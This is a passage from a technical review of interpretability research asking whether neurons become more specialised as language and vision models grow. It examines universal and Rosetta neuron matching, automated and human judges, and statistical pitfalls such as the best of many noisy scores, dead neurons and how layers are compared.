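A judge who sees only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly learns about a small part of its behaviour, and that part depends on which dataset the inputs come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the ten sentences that most strongly activate individual coordinates of BERT's final sentence representation. Coordinate 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in text from the website Quora, to historical events with dates in Wikipedia, and to people taking things out of pockets and bags in novels. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate.

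Two annotators also looked for patterns without being told how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single coordinates, but also in 82% of the sets for random directions. They did so in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Random directions produced so many patterns partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other.

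These coordinates do not form a privileged basis, so it is not surprising they do no better than random directions. The MLP neurons that Gurnee and colleagues tested, however, did beat random mixtures. Still, the experiment shows that a judge can see a clear theme even when no single coordinate is specialised. If larger models group similar text more tightly, their neurons could look more coherent without being more specialised. Showing judges several datasets and including random directions at every model size would help detect this.

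Zimmermann and colleagues also ran the test with weaker inputs, taking the more activating of the two new images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Participants' accuracy fell sharply for both models tested. This suggests that people understood much less of the units' behaviour than the original 80% accuracy implied.

However, a harder test of this kind can be unfair to very specialised units. A perfect detector for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would fire on only about 0.1% of images, so an image at its 99th percentile wouldn't normally show that class. The researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak for the images that activated a unit most strongly, which suggests that few of the units they tested were that specialised. But a fixed percentile would make the test harder for larger models if they have more of these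 units.

After publication, further experiments made Elhage and colleagues more pessimistic about their measure. They came to doubt that a neuron with one clear meaning at high activations usually has one clear meaning overall, particularly when researchers design a model so that its strongest activations have a clear meaning.

### Specialised neurons for unfamiliar concepts

Judges may also fail to recognise a specialised neuron because its concept is unfamiliar. OpenAI suggests that some neurons might represent single concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. If such neurons become more common as models grow, judges could miss a real increase in specialisation. The table shows how this could happen in two invented models.

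| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that are specialised | 30% | 40% |
| Specialised neurons that the judge recognises | 90% | 70% |
| Other neurons that the judge wrongly accepts | 10% | 10% |
| All neurons that the judge accepts | 34% | 34% |

The share of specialised neurons rises by a third, but the judge accepts the same share in both models. The roughly constant share in Elhage and colleagues' standard models could therefore hide an increase, or a decrease if judges mistakenly accept more neurons in large models.

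There is some evidence that learned features become harder to recognise. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel followed a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training data, its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. Units whose scores fell a lot seemed to fit this explanation, but the experiment doesn't show whether the later units were equally specialised.

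Heap and colleagues found that a direction's strongest activations tended to fall on one or a few tokens in random Pythia models, but were spread over more tokens in the later layers of trained ones, as one would expect of more abstract features. A detector for the word "the" is easy to explain and test, so an automated judge may give it a higher score than an equally specialised detector for an abstract idea.

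Judges' confidence is an unreliable check on their descriptions. Colin and colleagues had participants describe sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Participants were most confident about features from DINOv2, a model trained without labels, but their descriptions of these features agreed least with one another.

A better test would have judges of different ability score the same neurons from a small and a large model. If a stronger judge raises scores more for the large model, part of the original gap probably came from concepts that the weaker judge couldn't recognise. The test would also need random directions as a control, because a stronger judge may be better at inventing a theme for inputs that have little in common.

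## Matching neurons across independently trained models

Researchers can look for specialised neurons without labels or judges by comparing two networks. If the networks start from different random weights and both develop a neuron that fires on the same tokens, the match is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. A neuron for one common feature could well reappear in another network, whereas a neuron that mixes several unrelated features would reappear only if the other network happened to mix the same ones. Researchers call a neuron with a counterpart in another model a universal neuron or a Rosetta neuron. Counting such neurons doesn't require a list of features, but a match is only indirect evidence of specialisation.

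### Neurons shared by GPT-2 models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and calculated the Pearson correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in each of the others. This correlation is 1 when two neurons' activations rise and fall exactly together, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

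For each neuron, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted a baseline, its highest correlation with random mixtures of that model's neurons. As with sparse probes, the difference shows how much of the result depends on individual neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other models, was above 0.5.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) counted as universal. They usually fired rarely but strongly, as one would expect of specialised neurons, and most had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a single word, some to a comma in the previous position, and others to medical text. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one universal neuron responded to the letter and to tokens beginning with it.

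The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small but only 1.26% in Pythia 160M, which has the same number of neurons, so size can't explain this threefold difference. The researchers left the effect of size open, though the GPT-2 small figure might suggest that the share falls as models grow.

The share also depends on the threshold and the stage of training. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that 11.3% of neurons in GPT-2 small passed a threshold of 0.4 after 300,000 training steps, but only 2.4% passed 0.6. At 0.5, the share rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. They also report that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than setting all the others to zero. This is hard to believe as described, since the others make up about 95% of the neurons.

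### Matching models from different families

Dravid and colleagues extended this approach to models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They matched neurons across different model families (Pythia, GPT-2, Meta's OPT and Alibaba's Qwen2.5) instead of across different random starts. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose two models of about the same size from different families, and run both on the same 10 million or so tokens from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia.
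2. Average each neuron's activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both tokenizers share, so that the two models have values for the same positions.
3. Calculate the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other, across all layers.
4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match.

The last step removes one-sided matches. If 20 neurons in one model respond loosely to French and the other model has one clear French neuron, that neuron may be the best match for all 20, but this step keeps only the closest of them.

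The same step can also discard genuine duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons in GPT-2 often had near-duplicates in the same model. If duplicates become more common as models grow, and the two families duplicate the same features at different rates, this rule will miss more shared neurons in large models. Dravid and colleagues partly addressed this by accepting pairs in which each neuron was among the other's top k matches. They found more pairs, but the number of pairs still grew more slowly than the number of neurons.

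Unlike the GPT-2 study, the procedure also sets no minimum correlation, so two mixed neurons that share only one feature could count as a match if neither has a better partner.

### How the number of matches grows

Dravid and colleagues fitted the number of matches R as a power of the average number of neurons N in the two models:

R = c N^α

The exponent α was about 0.5 to 0.7 for all combinations of language model families. The models have between about 40,000 and 2 million neurons, a 50-fold range. With α = 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has 50^0.6, or about 10 times, as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls to about a fifth of its original value. With α = 0.5 it would fall to 14% of that value, and with α = 0.7 to 31%.

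No single comparison in the table covers the whole range. For the groups of three families, the researchers counted only neurons in the shared model that had a match in each of the other two models.

| Families matched | Number of sizes | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, OPT | 6 | 125M to 13B |
| OPT, Qwen2.5 | 5 | 1.3B to 32B |
| Pythia, GPT-2 | 3 | 124M to 1.5B |
| Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 | 3 | 124M to 1.5B |
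| Pythia, OPT, Qwen2.5 | 4 | 1.3B to 14B |

The power laws fit with an R² (the share of variance explained) of around 0.99, but a straight line on logarithmic axes can easily fit three to six steadily rising points. The evidence for an exact power law is weaker than the evidence that growth is slower than that of the number of neurons.

Dravid and colleagues matched vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters to image generators and found similar exponents. The exception was DINOv3, whose number of matches showed no steady trend with size, although its predecessor, DINOv2, did follow the trend. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps intermediate representations similar to those from earlier in training, and the researchers suspect that this changes how features are arranged among neurons. If so, the growth in matches depends on the training method as well as on size.

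### What the null baselines rule out

Mutual matching could in principle produce many accidental pairs. If the correlations between n neurons in one model and n in another were independent random numbers, any given pair would be a mutual best match with probability 1/(2n − 1). About half of the neurons would then have a match by chance, and the number of matches would grow in proportion to n.

Dravid and colleagues tested this with two null baselines. They applied the procedure to untrained networks, which gave very few matches and no consistent trend with size. They also shuffled the text positions in one of two trained models, so that each neuron kept its activation values but at the wrong positions. This left roughly 20 to 100 matches, again with no consistent trend. Chance produces so few matches, presumably because real correlations are far from independent and a few neurons can be the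 nearest neighbour of thousands of others.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* why such controls matter when comparing model sizes. Scores for the similarity of whole layers can rise with layer width even for unrelated representations, and the best score over all pairs of layers rises with depth because there are more pairs to choose from. After they corrected for these effects with shuffled inputs, much of the apparent convergence between larger models disappeared. These effects can't explain the growth in Rosetta neurons, because shuffling removes almost all of the matches.

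However, both baselines destroy all the information that the two models share. Unlike the random mixtures in the GPT-2 study, they don't show whether the shared information has to be in individual neurons. Random mixtures of one model's neurons could still have mutual best matches in another model if the two models represent similar things.

This matters for a comparison across sizes because larger models may have more in common with each other than smaller ones do. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained from different random starts became more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Repeating the matching with random mixtures of neurons at every size would show how many of the matches depend on single neurons.

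### Signs that matched neurons become more selective

Dravid and colleagues also report a "Neuron Polarization Effect", in which matched neurons become more selective as models grow while the rest remain unselective. In language models, they measured selectivity by how concentrated a neuron's effect is on a few tokens in the vocabulary. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing the final residual stream with that token's vector. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between a neuron's output weights and each token vector, then the excess kurtosis of these similarities. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and high when a few values lie far from the rest, as when a neuron strongly promotes a few tokens and barely affects the others.

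The mean for matched neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5. The mean for unmatched neurons stayed close to zero in all three families and fell slightly in Pythia.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) provides some support for the measure. It compares neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than about 90% of the random ones in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B.

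Kurtosis measures whether a neuron's effect is concentrated on a few tokens, not whether those tokens have anything in common. A neuron that promotes 25 words about football and 25 about chemistry can score as high as one that promotes 50 words about football. Some specialised neurons also score low. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 that promote tokens beginning with a space and suppress the others. If such a neuron split the vocabulary into equal halves, its excess kurtosis would be −2, the lowest possible value.

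The measure may also rise with size for purely geometric reasons. In a space with d dimensions, cosine similarities between unrelated directions vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. As the residual stream gets wider, similarities with unrelated tokens shrink, so the same similarity to a few related tokens stands out more.

Suppose a neuron has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with 0.1% of the vocabulary and is unrelated to the rest. If the token vectors otherwise point in random directions, the excess kurtosis of its similarities is about 4 in a residual stream of 768 dimensions (the width of Pythia 160M) and about 99 in one of 5,120 dimensions (the width of Pythia 12B). A neuron unrelated to any token stays near zero at both widths, so the flat curve for unmatched neurons doesn't rule out this effect of width. Real token vectors are not random, and the effect could be much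 smaller in practice, but a rise in kurtosis alone doesn't show that matched neurons have become more selective.

The evidence from vision models doesn't have this problem. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron, with maps of where it fired in each, and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. They did this for five sets of 100 matched neurons and five sets of 100 unmatched ones at each model size. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators, the share of neurons that passed this test rose with model size for matched neurons and fell for unmatched ones.

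To validate the judge, they had it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. Five were the neuron's next strongest images, and five came from the weaker half of its activations. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its judgements therefore contain real information, but the negative examples were easy, and all the neurons came from the smallest OpenCLIP model. The test can't show whether the judge is equally reliable for large models, or whether it would also find themes in random directions.

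### Code, mathematics and one JavaScript neuron

Dravid and colleagues then looked at what kinds of text activate matched language neurons most strongly. They collected the top 20 contexts for each neuron, sorted them into five categories, and divided each category's share of these contexts by its share of the text. Code and mathematics were increasingly over-represented at larger model sizes in Pythia and Qwen2.5. Random unmatched neurons showed no such trend.

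The mathematics category covers only DM Mathematics, a subset of the Pile made up of automatically generated school exercises. Research papers from arXiv count as scientific text instead.

The totals also can't show how specialised any one neuron is. Five neurons that each have four top contexts in every category give the same totals as five neurons that each respond to a different single category. The shift therefore shows only which domains the matched neurons respond to most strongly.

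A smaller experiment tests exclusivity directly. The researchers chose a matched neuron in Pythia 6.9B that JavaScript activated most strongly in the Pile, and used it to pick JavaScript functions out of CodeSearchNet, a collection of code in six languages. They ranked functions by the neuron's average activation and took the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection. The selection had an F1 score of 0.98.

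An unmatched neuron from the same layer, also chosen for its JavaScript contexts, scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. The unmatched neuron responded to web code more broadly, including a lot of PHP. When the researchers continued training a GPT-2 model on each selection, the matched neuron's data gave a perplexity of 3.02 on new JavaScript, compared with 3.23 for the unmatched neuron's data and 3.01 for correctly labelled data.

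This is strong evidence that the matched neuron is specialised, because the researchers chose it before looking at the test collection. But the experiment compares one neuron of each kind in one model, so it doesn't measure how specialisation changes with model size.

### Why the share of isolated features might fall

To explain these trends, Dravid and colleagues use the model outlined in the first section, in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The importance of the feature with rank r is

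w_r = C r^−β, with β greater than 1

Each feature's isolation score, s_r, is calculated from the neuron most specialised for that feature. It is the neuron's variance due to the feature divided by its variance due to everything else. A score of 3 means the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance.

The network's scores s_r maximise total value, the sum of w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to a total score of at most κN, where κ is a constant. The logarithm reflects diminishing returns, since making a mixed feature somewhat cleaner helps more than perfecting one that is already clean.

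At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any. The value of a little more isolation is w_r / (1 + s_r), so 1 + s_r must be proportional to r^−β. If r_0 is the rank at which isolation reaches zero, then

s_r = (r_0 / r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r_0, and 0 for the rest

The sum of these scores grows as r_0^β and must equal κN, so r_0 grows as N^(1/β). A feature counts as a Rosetta neuron if its score exceeds a fixed threshold τ, which holds for features up to rank r_0 (1 + τ)^(−1/β). The number of Rosetta neurons therefore also grows as N^(1/β).

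The table works this out for β = 2, κ = 1 and τ = 3.

| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank at which isolation ends | 101 | 1,001 |
| Features above the threshold | 50 | 500 |
| As a share of neurons | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Isolation score of feature 10 | 101 | 10,019 |

The model connects isolation to matching under the assumption that both networks rank features in the same order but mix in unrelated features independently. If a feature has the same score s in both networks, its best neuron in one network has a correlation of s/(1 + s) with its best neuron in the other. This is 0.5 for a score of 1 and 0.9 for a score of 9, so cleaner neurons are easier to match.

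Dravid and colleagues checked this in simulations, where the matching procedure recovered the predicted exponents to within about 0.05. But they built the simulated activations from the isolation scores that the theory predicts. The simulations therefore show that matching can find isolated features, but they don't test whether real networks allocate isolation this way.

The fitted exponents aren't a strong test either, because the researchers don't measure β separately. An exponent of 0.6 implies that β is 1.67, and the model could fit any exponent between 0 and 1.

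The result also depends heavily on the logarithm, which comes from measuring how much a neuron reduces uncertainty about a feature. It would be just as reasonable to measure how much the neuron reduces the squared error, which in the same setup is proportional to 1/(1 + s). The same derivation then gives a count that grows as N^(2/β) if β is above 2, and in proportion to N if β is below 2. With β = 1.67, the share of isolated features would not fall as models grow.

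It is plausible but uncertain that feature importance follows a power law. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes the mainstream view that loss falls as a power of model size because the data has power-law structure. It also describes a rival explanation, based on superposition and on errors averaging out across layers. A smooth fall in loss is therefore not enough to show that importance follows a power law.

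The theory also assumes superposition at every model size. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, superposition depends on weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The model represented nearly all features as overlapping when weight decay was weak, but when it was strong, the model represented only about as many features as it had dimensions. Model families trained with different weight decay might therefore not follow the same curve.

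### Selection by matching

The theory implies that matching favours selective neurons, because they correlate more strongly across models. In GPT-2, universal neurons were more selective than is typical for their layers. Matched neurons should therefore be more selective than unmatched ones at any single model size, so it is more informative to ask why the gap widens as models grow.

The gap in selectivity between matched neurons and the rest could widen with model size just because a smaller share of neurons is matched in larger models. Suppose selectivity has the same normal distribution at every size, but matching picks out the most selective 5% of neurons in a small model and the most selective 1% in a large one. The average matched neuron then rises from 2.1 to 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

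But this explanation also predicts that unmatched neurons become slightly more selective on average, from 0.11 to 0.03 standard deviations below the mean, because matching removes fewer of the best neurons from that group. Dravid and colleagues found the opposite in Pythia and in all three kinds of vision model, so the fall among unmatched neurons is harder to explain away than the rise among matched ones. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the typical neuron is less selective in larger Pythia models.

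Dravid and colleagues accept that their selectivity measures are proxies and ask readers to treat the results as relative trends between populations. A more direct test would skip matching, score every neuron, and compare the most selective 1% at each model size.

### A different set of neurons at each size

The researchers identify a new set of matched neurons at each model size, using a different partner model each time. For example, they match Pythia 160M with OPT 125M and Pythia 12B with OPT 13B. An increase in the average selectivity of matched neurons therefore doesn't show that the neuron for any given feature has become more selective.

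Suppose a small model has 100 matched neurons that each score 5. In a large model, the neurons for the same 100 features still score 5, but there are also 200 new matched neurons that each score 20. The average rises from 5 to 15, although none of the original features has a cleaner neuron.

The theory instead predicts that the neurons for important features become much cleaner and that new neurons enter just above the threshold. One could distinguish the two by matching Pythia models of different sizes with one another and following the same features. Using one fixed partner for all sizes would also help, because a larger partner may have cleaner neurons or more in common with the model under study. Requiring matches in three families makes the results less dependent on any one partner, but those partners still grow with the model.

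### Equal data and unequal training

Dravid and colleagues argue that greater exposure to code and mathematics can't explain the shift towards these domains in Pythia, because all the models saw the same mixture of text and the same number of tokens. This rules out differences in data as the cause, but not differences in tokens per parameter, which fall 75-fold from about 1,900 in Pythia 160M to about 25 in Pythia 12B.

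Less training could lower the share of matched neurons in large models. Nandan and colleagues saw this share rise by about a fifth when training tripled. If every tripling had the same effect, making up a 75-fold difference would roughly double the share in Pythia 12B. With an exponent of 0.6, that share is about 30% of the share in Pythia 160M, so doubling it would bring it to about 60%. This crude extrapolation relies on one small model, in which most of the rise came before the last third of the steps. It suggests that unequal training could account for a good part of the decline in the matched share, but probably not all of it.

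## Statistical effects of having more neurons to choose from

Pythia 6.9B has about 43 times as many neurons as Pythia 70M. Even if the neurons in both models were equally specialised, the highest score in the larger model would tend to be higher, because it has more chances of producing an extreme score. Neurons that fire rarely, neurons that never fire and the choice of layers can also make scores rise or fall with model size.

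### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose every neuron's score is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected highest score is about 3.9 among the 12,288 neurons of the smaller model and about 4.7 among the 524,288 of the larger one. Within a single layer, it is about 3.4 for 2,048 neurons and 4.0 for 16,384. This expected maximum grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of neurons.

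The size of this effect depends on the amount of labelled text. If a neuron is unrelated to a feature, its measured correlation with that feature over m independent examples varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√m. With 1,000 examples, the highest correlation produced by chance would be about 0.12 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger one. With 100,000 examples, the figures would be 0.012 and 0.015, and the difference would hardly matter.

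Probes that combine several neurons can reach higher correlations by chance than probes that use one. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) work out how strongly the best combination of s variables, chosen from p, will correlate with an outcome unrelated to all of them. This is the null baseline for a k-sparse probe, with s = k and p the number of neurons in the layer. If the neurons are independent, going from the best one to the best five roughly doubles the spurious correlation. In general, the baseline depends on how the neurons correlate with one another, so researchers have to estimate it from the data. A layer full of near-duplicate neurons offers fewer independent chances for a spurious match than its size suggests. *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (2015) extends the baseline beyond linear regression, which is useful because probes are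 usually classifiers.

### What held-out text removes

Researchers can remove this noise by choosing a neuron on one part of the text and scoring it on another. A neuron that did well only by luck on the first part will score at chance on the second, on average, however many neurons it was chosen from. Gurnee and colleagues scored their probes on held-out text, so lucky choices of neurons can't explain why they found sparser representations in larger models.

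However, they used the held-out scores to choose the best layer, and the smallest model has 6 layers while the largest has 32. If all layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of 6 would score about 1.3 standard errors too high and the best of 32 about 2.1. With a standard error of 0.015 in F1, this would inflate the largest model's score by about 0.012 more than the smallest's. The real effect is probably smaller, because all layers share the same test examples and so tend to have similar errors. Choosing the layer on a separate part of the text would remove this bias.

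Testing on held-out text doesn't remove correlations that are real but incidental. For example, a neuron for apostrophes will fire more on French than on German, without being a French neuron. Suppose the true correlations between neurons and French text have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in both models. The best neuron then has a correlation of about 0.39 in the smaller model and 0.47 in the larger one, and testing on more new text won't lower either figure. The larger model contains a better French detector, but its neurons as a population are no more specialised.

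A baseline for this effect must pick its best result from as many candidates as there are neurons. At k = 1, the random-mixture baseline that Gurnee and colleagues used at every model size compares the best of thousands of neurons with a single random mixture, so a wider layer gives the neurons more chances to score well but doesn't give the baseline any more. Their separate experiment on compound words was fairer because it picked the best from as many mixtures as there were neurons, but they ran it only in Pythia 1B. They also limited their probes to the 1,024 most promising neurons in each layer, but this doesn't make the pools equal, because they chose those neurons from 2,048 in the smallest model and 16,384 in the largest.

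*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally for such baselines. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses appeared to show a dead salmon's brain responding to social emotions. Probing and other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, so the paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative. For comparisons between model sizes, one alternative is that both models' neurons come from the same distribution and the larger model just has more of them.

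### Rare firing lowers the measured entropy

A neuron that fires equally often in five domains has an activation entropy of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. If it fires only 20 times in the sample, the counts are unlikely to be exactly 4 in each domain. Counts of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 give an entropy of 1.54, so the neuron looks slightly specialised by accident. With N independent firings over K domains, and equal amounts of text in each, the estimate is too low on average by roughly

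(K − 1) / (2N) nats

For five domains, this is 0.1 for 20 firings and 0.01 for 200. The formula is unreliable when N is very small. For example, a single firing always gives an entropy of 0.

Measured entropy tends to be too low when a neuron fires only a few times in the sample. This bias can create a trend with model size because neurons in larger models may fire less often. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) found this lower firing rate in the larger of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of tokens in a small model and its counterpart fires on 0.1% in a large one, both evenly across five domains. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, they fire about 200 and 20 times, and their average measured entropies are 1.60 and 1.51 nats.

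The problem is worse for studies that count the neurons with the lowest entropy. If every neuron fired exactly five times, one in 625 would fire in only one domain by chance and get an entropy of 0. That would be about 20 neurons in Pythia 70M and 839 in Pythia 6.9B.

Firings within one document are rarely independent. A neuron for tennis may fire 20 times in one article and nowhere else in the sample, which is closer to one observation than to 20. Counting the documents in which a neuron fires is safer than counting its firings. The bias is negligible in the language-neuron study by Tang and colleagues, who kept only neurons that fire very often, but it matters much more in a search for narrow neurons.

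Other counts of specialised neurons may have a similar weakness. Voita and colleagues counted token detectors, neurons that respond to a group of one to five tokens. To qualify, a neuron had to fire at least 95% of the time when one of these tokens appeared, and the tokens had to account for at least 95% of its firings. Larger models had more of these neurons, and the 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351, about 0.2% of its total. Their examples include convincing detectors for forms of "school" and "weather". But the definition sets no minimum number of firings, so a neuron that fired once, on a token that occurred once, would qualify. Repeating the count with a minimum such as 20 firings would show whether neurons that rarely fired affect the trend.

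### Dead neurons

A dead neuron is one that never fires on a large sample of text. Voita and colleagues ran more than 20 million tokens through the OPT models, whose ReLU neurons output exactly zero when inactive. The share of dead neurons grew with model size and exceeded 70% in some layers of the largest model. Nearly all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. The 350-million-parameter model had none, perhaps because it normalises the residual stream after each layer instead of before.

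Later counts of dead neurons vary widely between model families. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, checked the first, middle and last layers of several models. For activation functions other than ReLU, they counted a neuron as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
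| OPT 6.7B | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The growth in OPT may therefore not appear in newer model families. The fixed threshold also makes the comparison less certain, because activations may be larger in one model than in another. A small activation can also still matter if the neuron's output weights are large.

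The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, can also produce dead neurons. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied Muon, an optimizer that can keep giving very small updates to neurons whose gradients are already small. They found that about 5,630 of the 524,288 neurons in Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model trained with Muon, were dead, mostly in the first ten layers. In another model, Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer were dead. So a small model and a large model trained with different optimizers could differ for reasons unrelated to size.

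Width can also affect the share of dead neurons, at least when training forces activations to be sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models in which only a fixed number of neurons per layer could fire on each token. With a limit of eight, 3.5% of neurons were dead when the layer was 32 times as wide as the residual stream, and 22.9% were dead when it was 64 times as wide. The share rose even though they regularly reinitialised neurons that had stopped firing.

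A neuron that looks dead may respond to something extremely rare. If it fires once per 5 million tokens on average, it has an 82% chance of staying silent through 1 million tokens and a 2% chance of staying silent through 20 million. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports more than 30% dead neurons at its recommended setting. It counts a neuron as dead after a single training step of about 1 million tokens, so its figure isn't comparable with the OPT counts. Dewulf and colleagues found that more than 99% of the dead neurons in Rnj-1 were dead on web text, code and mathematics alike, which makes rare features a less likely explanation for that model. Voita and colleagues could not rule out rare features for OPT.

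How dead neurons are counted can reverse a trend. Suppose live neurons have an average selectivity of 0.30 in a small model and 0.35 in a large one, but 5% of the small model's neurons and 40% of the large model's are dead. If dead neurons count as 0, the averages are 0.285 and 0.21, so selectivity seems to fall with size. If a program instead assigns dead neurons an entropy of 0, they all look perfectly specialised. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports a smaller effect in real models. In one layer of two vision transformers, 5% to 7% of the neurons were dead, and leaving them out raised most average explanation scores by around 5%.

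Excluding dead neurons isn't always right, since it may remove the narrowest detectors in the network. Researchers should report results with and without dead neurons, and how many tokens they used to identify the dead ones.

### Which layers to compare

Layers in models of different depth have no natural one-to-one match. Researchers can match them by index, such as fourth layer with fourth layer, or by relative depth, such as first quarter with first quarter. The table shows how much this choice matters when an invented 8-layer model is compared with two 32-layer ones. In the 8-layer model, 20% of neurons in the first two layers are specialised, and 4% in the rest. In one 32-layer model, the 20% region grows with depth and covers the first eight layers. In the other, it still covers only the first two. All layers within a model are equally wide.

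| Share of specialised neurons | 8 layers | 32 layers, region grows | 32 layers, region stays at two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth layer | 4% | 20% | 4% |
| First quarter of the layers | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Whole model | 8% | 8% | 5% |

If the region grows, matching by index shows a fivefold increase in specialisation, while matching by relative depth shows no change. If the region stays at two layers, matching by index shows no change, while matching by relative depth shows a large fall.

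In OPT, the dead neurons occupy roughly the first half of the network at different model sizes, which favours matching layers by relative depth. But in LLaMA-2, the first two layers hold a similar share of the language neurons at every model size, which favours matching by index. A study should therefore show results for every layer, or at least for both ways of matching.

Sampling from the whole model doesn't avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues found signs that neurons near the input and output of Pythia models are more monosemantic than those in the middle. The first and last layers hold a third of the neurons in the 6-layer model but only a sixteenth in the 32-layer one. If the average monosemanticity score were 0.4 in those two layers and 0.2 in all others, the model average would fall from 0.27 to 0.21 just because the larger model has more middle layers. This can't fully explain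 why Wang and colleagues found lower scores in larger models, since the scores were also lower when plotted layer by layer.

### Why two studies of Pythia disagree

Gurnee and colleagues found that representations were sparser on average in larger Pythia models, while Wang and colleagues found that the typical neuron was less selective. Both can be true because the first result concerns the most selective neurons and the second concerns those in the middle of the distribution.

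Having more neurons can produce both results without any increase in specialisation. Suppose scores for a feature are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the mean is 0.30 in a small model and 0.25 in a large one, so the typical neuron is worse in the large model. With the numbers of neurons in Pythia 70M and 6.9B, the expected best score is still higher in the large model, at 0.72 compared with 0.69 in the small one.

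Both results could also occur if some neurons really become more specialised while most become less so, as in the polarisation that Dravid and colleagues report. The table compares the small model with three possible large models. The first has only the lower scores just described. The second also has a single dedicated neuron that scores 0.95, and in the third, 1% of neurons score 0.95. The last row gives the average best score in random pools of 12,288 neurons.

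| | Small model | Large, lower scores only | Large, one dedicated neuron | Large, 1% dedicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Best of all neurons | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average best in equal pools | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

All three large models have a lower average score and a higher best score than the small one. Comparing equal-sized pools of neurons from each model shows that the first large model's higher best score comes from having more neurons to choose from, and that the third has a real population of specialised neurons. But this comparison almost always misses the dedicated neuron in the second, because a pool of this size contains any given neuron only 2.3% of the time.

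Plotting the best score against pool size would reveal the difference between the two large models. With pools of half the neurons, the average best score is about 0.71 in the first large model and 0.83 in the second. A neuron that scores far above what the rest of the distribution predicts is a good candidate for a real specialist. Researchers should still test it on text from another source, as Dravid and colleagues did with their JavaScript neuron, because an incidental correlation in one dataset may not hold in another.

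Pool size alone is unlikely to explain what Gurnee and colleagues found in the real Pythia models. Having more neurons should help the search for every feature, yet sparsity increased for only some kinds of feature. Pool size could still account for some of the increase, since neuron splitting may have hidden its effect on the other kinds.

Wang and colleagues also provide some evidence that both trends can occur together. Besides testing random neurons, they used sparse probes to find the ten best neurons in each model. For human languages, these had high F1 scores at every model size, even as the scores of random neurons fell. For programming languages, the ten best neurons in the smallest model were clearly worse than those in the larger models. However, the random units may have been residual stream coordinates, in which case the two studies didn't measure the same kind of unit.

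### A procedure with equal pools

The following procedure would separate most of these effects.

1. Run the same labelled text through every model and divide it by document into three parts, for choosing neurons, choosing layers and final scoring.
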